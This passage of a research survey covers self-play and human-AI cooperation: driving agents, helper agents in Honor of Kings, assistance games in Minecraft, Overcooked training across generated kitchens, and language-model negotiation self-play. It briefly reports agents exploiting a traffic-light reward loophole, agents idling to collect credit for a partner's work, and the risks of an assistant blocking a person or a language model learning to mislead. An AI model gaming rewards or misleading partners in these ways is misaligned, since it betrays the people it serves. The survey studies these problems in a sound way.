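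Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Driving may also require less from strangers than an alliance does. A careful driver can avoid most accidents by leaving room, whereas a Diplomacy player needs another player to give a particular order at the right moment.

### More practice and a little human data

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) returned to the human penalty with much more training in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Their agents trained for 20 billion steps, up from 140 million in the earlier study and equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The agents earned a point for reaching the destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. They received no rewards related to lanes or traffic lights.

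Among recorded drivers, agents trained by plain self-play collided in 2.7 percent of scenes, down from 27 percent in 2024. The studies used different simulators and rewards, so extra training may not explain the whole improvement. The improvement still suggests that much of the earlier failure came from limited training rather than from conventions that clashed with people's.

A penalty based on 30 minutes of driving reduced collisions that were the agent's fault from 2.1 to 0.7 percent. Using 30 hours of driving gave 0.8 percent, so the extra data did not reduce these collisions further. The researchers also saw plain self-play agents sometimes squeeze through narrow gaps where the regularised agents waited for others to pass.

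Thirty minutes of human data made the agents safer for other vehicles, but they left the road in 1.4 percent of scenes, up from 0.6 percent. The share of scenes completed without any failure stayed at about 97 percent.

Without human data, self-play driving depends heavily on the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained Gigaflow-style policies on a detailed map of a real city. Their agents scored below Gigaflow on two benchmarks, partly because they exploited a loophole in the traffic-light reward and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

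Self-play does not always help, either. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage over training with a single learning car, whereas *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that self-play produced better training examples for a camera-based driver. Both compared scores in simulation rather than how well the cars got along with people.

### What copying people costs

Penalising agents for departing from human behaviour requires recordings of people. Half an hour of recordings was enough to improve a simulated driver, but Cicero used 125,261 games that people had played online. Recordings also reflect the habits of the people who made them, so an agent trained to stay close to human behaviour in one place may learn the wrong habits for another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reduces this problem by continuing self-play on maps of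 the new city, without recordings of its drivers.

The cloned policy also includes people's mistakes and errors in the recordings. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the driving actions they had estimated from Waymo's data, the vehicles left the road more than 12 percent of the time. Their regularised agents avoided many of these bad actions and left the road in 2 to 4 percent of the training scenes. But the rate rose as the researchers increased the penalty, which suggests the agents were copying some of the errors.

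*TerraZero* (2026) adds the objection that the penalty ties an agent to recorded behaviour and discourages it from exploring better ways to drive. It trains without demonstrations, as does *SHRED* (2026), which gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards and ways of moving. The value of this freedom depends partly on how other road users respond to unfamiliar driving, which recordings cannot show. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest letting people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality.

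## From winning alongside a person to helping that person (2022 onward)

Diplodocus and Cicero predicted people's moves well, but they used those predictions to raise their own scores. Nothing in their training rewarded them for helping other players get what they wanted. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent worked on this problem in Honor of Kings, a mobile game similar to Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy the crystal in each other's base. Tencent's strongest agent, Wukong, learned to win in teams made up only of agents, and it easily beats strong human players. The researchers wanted to know whether further training could make such an agent useful to a teammate who wants more from the game than a win.

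### Agents that take requests

Zhang (2022), in *Towards Controllable Agent in MOBA Games with Generative Modeling*, built Honor of Kings agents that help players by responding to their signals to attack, retreat or assemble. The agents learned by copying top human players rather than by competing. They obey a command only if its target is among the places where their model predicts a player would go next, so they can refuse orders that make little sense.

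In an online trial, teams of two people and three agents played against five agents. Teams with the obedient agents won 76.7 percent of games, compared with 75.5 percent for teams with Tencent's standard imitation-trained agents. Zhang doesn't report how many games were played, so this small difference may be due to chance.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, started from the competitive agent Wukong. They trained it further with its usual rewards plus one for moving towards a commanded place. A separate network, the selector, then learned through self-play which of the teammates' commands would bring the most reward. The agents could also send commands to people.

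Thirty experienced players tested the agents, half of them from the top 1 percent of players and half from the top 30 percent. These are the win rates for teams of one person and four agents, against a fixed team of agents:

| Agents' response to commands | Ordinary players | Strong players |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 23% | 42% |
| Carry out a random command | 5% | 28% |
| Carry out the most valuable command | 37% | 54% |

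Accepting players' commands helped only when the agents were selective. The selective agents still carried out 73 percent of strong players' commands and 61 percent of ordinary players'. People followed 73 to 79 percent of these agents' commands, but only about 40 percent of those from the agents that chose at random. The advantage also held in teams with two or three strong players.

However, the selector rated each command by the game rewards it was likely to bring. An agent that accepted a command still chose its own actions once it arrived. The agents were better at winning with a person, but a player could not count on their help with anything that did not also help the team.

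### What players want besides winning

For their next study, *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues asked players about their goals. Thirty experienced players, again half strong and half ordinary, could each vote for up to five goals from a list of eight and add others. A high MVP score, which rates a player's individual performance, got more votes than any other goal, including victory. The other goals in the top five were victory, taking part in more team fights, having more highlights (killing several opponents in quick succession) and collecting more resources.

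The researchers turned the four personal goals into rewards for events in the game. For example, the agent gained 1 point for a kill or an assist by the person, lost 1 for a death, and gained 2 for a highlight. The four goals were the group's favourites, so the agent would pursue them for everybody, including a player who cared only about winning.

The simplest way to use these rewards is to add them to the agent's own:

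objective = expected value of (W + α × P)

W is the agent's usual return from fighting and winning, P is the person's return on the four goals, and α, set to 2, determines how much the person's goals count. Gao and colleagues retrained a copy of Wukong this way, with a model trained to imitate strong human players as its teammate.

In 10,000 simulated games, the human model did much better on its personal goals than it had with the original Wukong, but the team won far fewer games. The agent neglected its other jobs and followed its teammate for the entire game, because staying close raised the teammate's participation and highlights.

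The researchers attribute this to P including everything the person achieves without help. If a strong player wins a fight while the agent stands idle nearby, the agent still receives the reward, and learning may reinforce the idling.

### Rewarding only the gain

Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, tries to separate the agent's contribution from the person's. It has two stages:

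1. The original Wukong plays with the human model without learning. A network learns to predict, for each situation s, the return on personal goals that the person will earn from there. This is the baseline, B(s).
2. The agent resumes training. After each action, the gain is P − B(s), the amount by which the person did better than the baseline. A second network learns M(s), the average gain in cases where the gain is positive.

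The agent then adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to:

A + α × (P − B(s) − M(s))

A measures how much higher the agent's own return was than expected after taking the action. A positive total makes the action more likely in that situation, and a negative total makes it less likely.

Suppose the baseline is 10 points and positive gains average 3. If the agent joins a fight and the person earns 15, the gain is 5 and the second term is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, which encourages the agent to join. If the agent stands by and the person earns 10, the gain is zero, and the method is meant to filter out the case so that the agent learns only from help that worked. The baseline is not quite what the person would achieve alone, because Wukong's ordinary play already gives a teammate some help.

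Subtracting the baseline cannot explain the improvement by itself. B(s) and M(s) depend on the situation but not on the action, so they shift the rating of every action by the same amount. Because the action probabilities add up to 1, the average update without the filter would be the same as with the simple sum. The filter changes the update, but the paper's step-by-step listing applies it only to the network that predicts gains. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from the idea of gain and how much from how these changes affect noisy training.

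In half of the training games, all the teammates were agents, which helped Wukong keep its original skill. The second stage took 40 hours on 288 graphics processors. In simulation, the resulting agent improved results on most of the personal goals more than the simple sum had, and its win rate fell only slightly.

### Thirty players try the retrained agent

The 30 players then played 20 games each, without knowing whether their four teammates were original Wukong agents or retrained ones. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to match those of strong players. They left out the agent trained on the simple sum because it lost so often. The evidence against that approach therefore comes only from simulation.

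| Result | Strong players, original | Strong players, retrained | Ordinary players, original | Ordinary players, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
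| Overall preference (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

Ordinary players did better on all four personal goals with the retrained agents than strong players did with the original ones. On the two rating scales, a 3 meant the experience was close to playing with human teammates. Strong players gave the original Wukong about a 3 and ordinary players gave it less, while both groups rated the retrained agents well above 3.

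The agents' behaviour in individual games suggests why. In one game, the original Wukong competed with its human teammate for a monster that yields resources, whereas the retrained agent left the monster to the person in a similar scene. One player commented that the retrained agent "frequently helps me do what I want to do". Another wrote that the original agents made them feel "isolated and undervalued". Testers of OpenAI Five's cooperative mode had also felt supported, although that agent had not been trained to support them.

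The drop in win rate is less certain than the other results. If each player had ten games with each kind of agent, which fits the reported percentages, every column in the table is based on 150 games. In that case, the retrained agents won eight fewer games with strong players and six fewer with ordinary ones. Differences this small can easily arise by chance, and Gao and colleagues report no significance test. But the win rate also fell slightly in the much larger simulation, which suggests that the drop is real.

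### How many wins is help worth?

The researchers told players to win as often as they could and paid them $5 per game plus $2 for a victory, but players still preferred the agents that won less often. A win rate five percentage points lower costs a player only about ten cents a game. The players' choice shows that people will give up a few wins for a bigger part in the game when little is at stake, but they might choose differently in a match that mattered to them. The researchers also told players that the agents would help with individual goals, which may have led players to value this help more.

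Raising α improved results on the personal goals in simulation but lowered the win rate, so somebody has to decide how many wins to give up for a better experience. When α was too high, the team lost so often that the person's MVP score suffered as well. Gao and colleagues also tried a version that helps the person only when the agent's estimate of the team's prospects exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold brought more wins and less help, and they suggest setting it to suit the player.

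That works for one person among four agents, the only kind of team tested. In a team with several people, a monster left to one player is unavailable to the others. A player who mainly wants to win would also lose more games so that a teammate could have highlights. The agent would then need a rule for weighing one person's goals against another's, and its training provides none.

### Warmth and competence

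The players' preference for a less successful but more helpful agent fits an earlier experiment. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) examines two qualities that people quickly judge in anyone they meet. Competence is how effectively someone pursues their own interests, and warmth is how well those interests align with the interests of the person judging them.

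The researchers trained agents by self-play in Coins, a mixed-motive game in which two players walk around a small room and pick up coins. Each coin has one player's colour. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take every coin they can, their combined score stays around zero.

Some agents learned to maximise only their own reward, while others were also built to seek equal rewards for both players. The second group learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers made a clumsy version of each kind by replacing half of its actions, then tested the four agents with 501 people in three studies.

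In the first two studies, 200 people played one-minute games with all four agents, rated each one's warmth and competence, and said which they preferred. They preferred the generous agents. Ratings of warmth and competence together predicted these preferences better than participants' game scores did. People were less likely to prefer an agent they saw as more competent, which the researchers had not expected. This may be partly because a skilful selfish agent takes more of a person's coins, but the effect remained after the researchers accounted for the person's score.

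The third study tested whether people would act on such preferences. Each of 301 people played one game with one agent, then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. People who found the agent warmer were more likely to keep it, while perceived competence made no significant difference (p = 0.88). In this version, a generous partner earned the person 2 points with every coin it took, so people also had a financial reason to keep it.

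Some people took advantage of the generous agents and felt guilty about it. One held back, writing that an agent had been too nice, "so I tried not to take many points from them". An agent that serves others can evidently be easy to exploit.

A selfish partner in Coins harms the other player, so warmth may matter less when both players share a reward. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested three cooperative agents with 66 people. An agent that predicts its partner's intentions averaged 476 points with people, compared with 356 for GAMMA and 370 for GOAT, Chaudhary and colleagues' adversarial method. It was the first choice of 48 participants. Most participants in this study therefore preferred the highest-scoring partner, perhaps because it scored well by adapting to them.

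Results from other cooperative games are less simple. In the Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, how well a bot worked with other bots predicted people's preferences better than the team's score did. In a 2025 experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration* (unrelated to Shah's piece of the same name), players collected circles with an AI partner. One participant felt that a partner that kept turning towards the most valuable circles "was competing against me", and preferred one that stayed in its own part of the platform.

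### When the agent does not know the goal

The retrained Wukong pursued goals that its designers had written down in advance. In an assistance game, the assistant instead has to infer the goal from what a person does. The two receive the same reward, but that reward depends on a goal that only the person knows. The assistant's best policy is the one with the highest expected return given all the goals the person might still have.

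Suppose the person is building a house whose design the assistant cannot see, and both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one. If the assistant thinks a block is correct with probability p, placing it earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points. When p is below 0.5, the assistant does better to wait and watch, leaving aside the chance to fix mistakes later. It also gains nothing by merely appearing helpful, because its score depends on the person's true goal rather than their approval.

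The person's behaviour can also show what they want. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person is building one of two possible shapes from blocks, and the next block can usually go either on top or to the side. Someone who knows that the robot is watching can choose the placement that reveals which shape they want. If the two can talk, the assistant can also ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses assistance games to work out when an assistant should ask a question, and tests the method on simulated users who differ from the assistant's model of them.

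Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied assistance games in which the same two players interact over many rounds. Their algorithms let the pair earn about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint plan would have earned, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero. They also proved that no practical algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every such game, though a particular task may be much easier than the worst case.

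### AssistanceZero builds houses in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals in the block-building game Minecraft. At the start of each episode, the person receives the plan of a house, which the assistant does not see. The two share a reward for correct blocks, and the assistant trains without opponents.

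Ordinary reinforcement learning failed. An untrained assistant mostly places wrong blocks, so it soon learned to build almost nothing. The shared reward also varied with the person's actions, which made it hard for the assistant to detect the effect of its own. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself. In Honor of Kings, by contrast, the concern was that the agent would get credit for its partner's work.

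AssistanceZero separates working out the person's goal from acting on it. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next action. A planner uses both predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action, much as AlphaZero plans its moves in chess and Go.

The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Simulated people trained purely by reinforcement learning built far too fast, finishing about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for real people. They also produced the worst assistants. Those cloned from 18 recorded games built too slowly. The best simulated person combined cloning with planning, as piKL does in Diplomacy. Working with it, AssistanceZero built about a quarter of each house and reduced the person's block actions from 245 to 179.

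Sixteen people then practiced building a house and afterward built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, an expert human's at 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Several were impressed that when they corrected a mistake by breaking one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke the other wrong ones.

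The study is small, and its comparison with imitation is limited because the imitator learned to help from only nine recorded games. But it shows that an agent can be useful to real people without knowing their goal at the start, at least when the goal is to build a house.

### Two different starting points

The Minecraft assistant succeeds when the person has less to do, while the retrained Wukong succeeds when the person achieves more themselves. Either goal could be wrong for a particular player. Someone who enjoys placing blocks would enjoy the game less with AssistanceZero, because its reward does not depend on who places them. An assistance game could account for this preference only if its designers listed it among the possible goals.

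Researchers have begun to compare different kinds of help directly. *What Can I Do for You* (2026) has people play a virtual-reality game with a companion that either carries out spoken commands or pushes all the stones into place by itself. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) offers people in a bargaining game an AI adviser, a coach or a delegate that acts for them.

Competitive training gave Wukong the fighting skill that an Honor of Kings teammate needs and a house-building assistant does not. But any habits learned from beating opponents are already in place when the helpful training begins. Ngo worries that old motives may survive underneath, and the good results after 40 hours of retraining do not rule this out. An agent trained from the start in an assistance game has never been rewarded for defeating anyone, though it may still learn the wrong idea of what people want if the simulated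 person it trains with is unrealistic.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by giving a skilled competitive agent a teammate whose goals it has to infer. The retrained Wukong already adapts to a person's recent play, but it pursues the same four goals for every player.

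## Varying the world as well as the partner (2022 to 2026)

Most of the Overcooked agents described so far learned to cook in a single kitchen and were tested with new partners there. Many of them would have failed if the pot had been moved. Several groups have since trained agents in large numbers of generated kitchens, both to produce agents that could work in any kitchen and to test Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that varied kitchens might teach an agent to coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

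### Varied levels and varied co-players, measured separately

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) studied four games. In HarvestPatch, a mixed-motive game, six players pick apples that stop growing back if the players strip a patch bare. In Traffic Navigation, eight players cross a small grid to reach their own destinations and lose points when they collide. The other two were Overcooked, the only game in which the agents learned from a common payoff, and a simplified Capture the Flag for two teams of two.

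In the first experiment, agents learned by self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels, then played on 100 new ones. In all four games, the gap between scores on practised levels and on new levels shrank as the number of levels grew, and it nearly vanished at about 1,000. Agents sometimes did worse on the levels they had practised, as these Elo ratings from Capture the Flag show:

| Levels in training | Rating on a practised level | Rating on new levels |
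|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

McKee and colleagues also mixed agents from different training runs. In new Overcooked kitchens, a pair scored higher if either agent had trained in more kitchens, so varied training also made an agent a better partner. In HarvestPatch, the highest rewards went to agents trained on a single level that joined a group trained on many, and the lowest went to agents trained on many levels that joined a group trained on one. Perhaps the broadly trained groups took better care of their apples and a greedy newcomer benefited, but McKee and colleagues did not test this.

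The second experiment used a single level and varied the number of agents learning together from one to eight, or to 16 in Capture the Flag. In every game, agents from larger populations behaved more differently from one another in the same situation. This raised scores only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, and most of the gain came from the first few agents added. The Capture the Flag rating rose from 751 with one agent to 936 with two, but only from 1,123 with eight to 1,145 with 16.

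Because the researchers measured each effect separately, the results don't show whether varied partners still help once the levels vary. No people took part, and in Capture the Flag the two teammates always came from the same population, so agents met agents from other populations only as opponents.

### One partner and a great many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, made a bolder claim, that varied worlds can take the place of varied partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains one agent with only its own copy as a partner:

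CEC objective = average of J(π, π; m) over generated worlds m

J(π, π; m) is the expected return when two copies of policy π play in world m. Ordinary self-play maximises this return in a single world. Fictitious Co-Play also trains in one world but varies the partner.

In a small game that illustrates the idea, two players start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares, each equally far from both players. The players lose a point on every step and gain three on each step that they spend on different green squares. If they walk straight to different squares, they lose a point on each of the first three steps and gain a net two on each of the other 97. They score 191 points out of a possible 200, or 0.955.

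Self-play agents learn which player goes up and which goes down, but agents from another run may have learned the reverse. An agent trained with varied partners can learn to take whichever square the other player leaves, but it fails if the squares move. CEC agents trained with random starting points and square locations, never including the original arrangement. In cross-play, they averaged 0.931 in that arrangement and 0.966 across 100 other new arrangements, some of which allow shorter paths.

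A harder version of the game gives less support to the claim. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares that give rewards in the same way, which doubles the number of equally good solutions from two to four. CEC's cross-play score in the fixed arrangement fell by more than half, to 0.404, although the paper calls the reduction slight. CEC still scored higher than training with varied partners (0.251) and self-play (0.083).

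For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens as follows:

1. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and removes everything else.
2. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter in random places that a cook can reach.
3. It adds more of these objects in the wall spaces that remain.
4. It places the two cooks at random, one on each side if a counter divides the room.
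5. It turns about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and replaces any whose objects are arranged as in a test kitchen.

The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens. The agents trained for three billion steps, or roughly ten million games, so they hardly ever saw the same kitchen twice. The five test kitchens were still partly familiar, because every generated kitchen reuses their walls, so the agents had already cooked in the same rooms with the equipment in other places.

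### Why varied worlds might discourage conventions

Two cooks who share a reward have no rival to create an autocurriculum for them. Once they have a routine that works, they have no reason to change it, so self-play in one kitchen soon stops providing new experience, and generated kitchens provide it instead.

Training in millions of kitchens also makes it harder for an agent to rely on a routine that works in only one, such as walking to the third square from the left and pressing a button. It has to learn that onions go into pots and then look for a pot. Jha and colleagues found that individual self-play agents in Counter Circuit mostly followed one route and used at most one pot. CEC agents moved around more of the kitchen and spent the most time near the equipment, including both pots. They should therefore find it easier to take over another job when a person is already doing the first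 one.

CEC agents practise in many unusual situations, like the self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues started from varied positions. This practice may make them less likely to get stuck when a stranger does something unexpected, so some of the benefit may have little to do with conventions.

Varying the world does not remove conventions that work in every world. An agent could practise on a million paths and still learn to keep left, because keeping left works on all of them. Similarly, Jha and colleagues' program rotates kitchens but does not mirror them, so a clockwise route stays clockwise. (Gigaflow, the driving simulator, did mirror its maps.) Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a group of agents with the CEC method and examined what each did in the same corner of Coordination Ring while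 holding an onion. Some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

### CEC with strangers and with people

In cross-play in the five standard kitchens, CEC agents scored higher on average than agents trained in those kitchens by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner acts at random part of the time and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero. Training a CEC agent for another 100 million steps in one kitchen improved its cross-play there but worsened its cross-play in new kitchens.

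The comparison with Fictitious Co-Play did not hold up in a test by another group. Kang and colleagues ran CEC alongside their own state-blocking method and obtained these cross-play scores:

| Kitchen | CEC | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 52 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 175 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 219 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 81 | 140 | 160 |

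CEC's average over these four kitchens is 132, close to the 131 that Jha and colleagues report over all five. If the two groups scored the games the same way, their results differ mainly in how well Fictitious Co-Play did. CEC was again at a disadvantage as the only one of the three not trained in the test kitchens, but it also had 100 times as many training steps as the other two.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, who played with each kind of agent in random order. CEC agents scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did (p < 0.001), but lower than E3T agents. Participants nevertheless rated CEC the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable partner, and the least frustrating. It also collided with them least often.

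The researchers suggest that CEC agents learned a general habit of getting out of the way, which people like but can lower the score. An agent that adapts to people also adapts to their poor strategies. E3T agents may have scored more by sticking to a plan they had practised in that kitchen. CEC was the better choice for someone who wants a pleasant partner, and it came impressively close to E3T in kitchens it had never seen. However, the study provides no evidence that training in varied worlds is the best preparation for scoring well with people in a known kitchen.

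### Training a population across worlds

Jha and colleagues tried varying both the world and the partner by training E3T agents in generated kitchens, with partners that acted at random half of the time. The agents averaged 28 in cross-play in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for CEC alone. During training they earned about half as much reward as CEC agents did in the same time, and the researchers suspected that the agents needed larger networks and more training.

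Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes two of CEC's developers, succeeded with a different combination. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first uses CEC to train several partners separately, each across many kitchens. As in Fictitious Co-Play, the researchers then train a cooperator with a frozen population, here made up of six of these agents and versions saved earlier in their training:

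CECP objective = average of J(π, p; m) over worlds m and partners p

The cooperator also has to predict what will happen next. One part of its network condenses everything it has seen in the game into a list of numbers, z. A second part uses z to choose an action, and a third uses z and that action to predict the next state of the kitchen. Training then maximises:

CECP objective − λ × average of −log(probability given to the state that actually came next)

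The number λ sets the weight given to prediction. The next state depends on the kitchen's layout and the partner's move, so accurate prediction requires z to contain information about both. For example, if the partner is about to put an onion in the pot, the cooperator must anticipate this to predict the pot's contents.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the cooperator without the prediction task, its cross-play scores were clearly lower throughout training. They also found that z came to reflect the partner's skill. A simple classifier could tell from z whether a simulated partner came from early, middle or late in training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same test on a CEC agent's network did not work. Among human players, those the classifier placed in the late group reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the relationship was loose.

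The cooperator used this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, it held an onion while the nearer pot contained one onion and the upper pot contained two. With a skilled partner, it tended to use the nearer pot, since the partner would probably bring another onion. With a beginner, it more often walked to the upper pot and completed that soup itself.

### A new place and a new partner at once

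Zhang and colleagues first compared the methods in a foraging game. Two agents move on a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers tested familiar and new goal positions, each with both familiar and new partners.

All the methods did well when both the partner and the goal positions were familiar. Agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play with fixed goals failed when the goals moved. CEC agents coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new they earned about half as much as CECP agents. Training in many worlds had therefore not stopped CEC agents from forming conventions that new partners did not share. CEC also struggled in the game with pink squares once there were more equally good ways to succeed.

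In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens and outscored CEC in 100 new ones. Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people and assigned each to one kitchen, either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played one game of 200 steps with each of six agents, trained by CECP, CEC, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population training, CoMeDi and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five. Participants also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

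A more varied population is unlikely to explain CECP's advantage over methods that trained in the test kitchens. On a measure of how much partners' actions differ in the same situation, its population averaged 0.30 across the five kitchens, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Practice in many kitchens, the prediction task or both must have contributed. But the comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC when playing with people in the earlier study, or GAMMA and state blocking.

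### Are varied worlds enough?

The foraging game is good evidence that varied worlds are not always enough. The benefit of varied partners in Overcooked is less clear, because CECP differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction task. The ablation shows that prediction matters, but there is no comparison with a CEC agent that learns to predict while playing only with its copy. If that agent did as well as CECP, the partner population would be unnecessary. CECP also needs about seven times as much training as a single CEC agent, because its six partners and cooperator are each trained for three billion steps.

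Other studies also suggest that varied kitchens need to come with suitable partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained in 6,000 generated kitchens with earlier versions of itself as partners. The training method most often chose the combinations of kitchen and partner in which the pair scored worst. When tested with 20 people in five new kitchens, the agent outscored those trained by rival methods in all but the hardest kitchen. Two of the rival methods also used many kitchens but trained by self-play alone. As with CECP, though, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partners, because the method also chose its kitchens differently.

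The third comparison method was MAESTRO, which was designed for two-player zero-sum games and selects opponents and worlds by the learner's estimated regret. In cross-play it did worse than choosing kitchens at random. As training went on, it stored more and more easy kitchens, while You and colleagues' method stored harder ones. Chaudhary and colleagues' search for difficult partners shows that regret can work in a shared-reward game, but they calculated it from how well each partner played with a copy of itself, whereas MAESTRO estimates it from errors in the learner's own predictions. A training method that suits competition may therefore need changes before it can produce good partners.

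Training on varied kitchens can also fail if the generator is poor. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test with new partners in unfamiliar kitchens. According to Jha and colleagues, the agents trained for it did badly with new partners, and its generator could produce kitchens where it was impossible to make soup.

The same group later found a cheaper source of varied partners. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025), each practice partner is a copy of the learner that acts at random for some share of its moves, often with a bias towards certain actions. The share varies from partner to partner, whereas E3T fixes it in advance. The method then picks the partners with which the learner's returns vary most, since it sometimes succeeds with them and sometimes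 fails. When the kitchens vary too, it scores each pair of kitchen and partner by:

variance of the returns / (average return)²

Dividing by the squared average stops kitchens with high scores from dominating the choice. In the standard kitchens, with a fixed layout during training, the method averaged 94 points with unfamiliar simulated partners, compared with 77 for E3T. It still averaged 90 without the selection step, so most of the improvement came from the wider range of partners. The agents also outscored their rivals when playing with people, who found them more adaptive and less frustrating. Jha and colleagues' combination may therefore have failed more because its partners were always half random than because it varied partners and worlds together.

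On balance, an agent that has to work in new environments needs to train in varied ones, which also helps it work with unfamiliar partners. Training with varied partners probably adds the most when a task has several equally good solutions and the layout does not favour one of them.

All the cooperative agents tested with people in these studies learned from a shared reward. XLand varied the worlds, goals and rivals together, but its tests included no human partners. The agents in McKee and colleagues' Capture the Flag came closest to combining competition with measured variety, but they never played with an unfamiliar teammate. Researchers could fill this gap by training agents to beat opponents in many generated worlds, then comparing them with CEC agents as partners for people in a new cooperative task.

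## Language models trained by playing against themselves (2024 to 2026)

A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing before it plays its first game, unlike an Overcooked agent, which starts training with no knowledge of people. The language model can already talk to its partners, so self-play may be less likely to teach it private conventions. But a model that learns which messages help it win may also learn to mislead. Cicero's language model learned to imitate messages from recorded human games, while the models in more recent studies learn from the results of what they write. Most of these studies tested the models only with other models. People took part in two of the main experiments, one on negotiation and one on sales pitches.

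### One negotiation with three rewards

The most direct comparison of competitive and cooperative training used an older model, GPT-3.5. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained it to divide a few books, hats and balls with another player. Each player knows only what the items are worth to them. After exchanging messages, the players privately submit the items they want. If the two claims don't add up exactly to the items available, both players score zero. Otherwise:

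reward = own points + λ × other player's points

With λ = 1 this is a common-payoff game, with λ = 0 a mixed-motive game, and with λ = −1 a zero-sum game. For each version, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers trained the model to imitate the dialogues that scored above average, then repeated the process up to ten times. They also collected 1,175 dialogues between the models and people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. These are the average scores before training and at their best:

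| Reward | With a copy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' points (λ = 1) | 0.7 to 12.1 | 4.6 to 11.6 |
| Own points only (λ = 0) | 0.4 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 4.9 |

Self-play on a shared reward therefore improved the model's play with people, unlike in Overcooked. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to playing with its own copy, and that a model trained on many people's writing may act like a varied population. But the cooperative model's score with people began to fall before the tenth round. Most of the improvement came from learning to complete a deal. When each player kept their own points, the share of games with people that ended in agreement rose from 13 to 77 percent, but the value of completed deals did not rise with further training.

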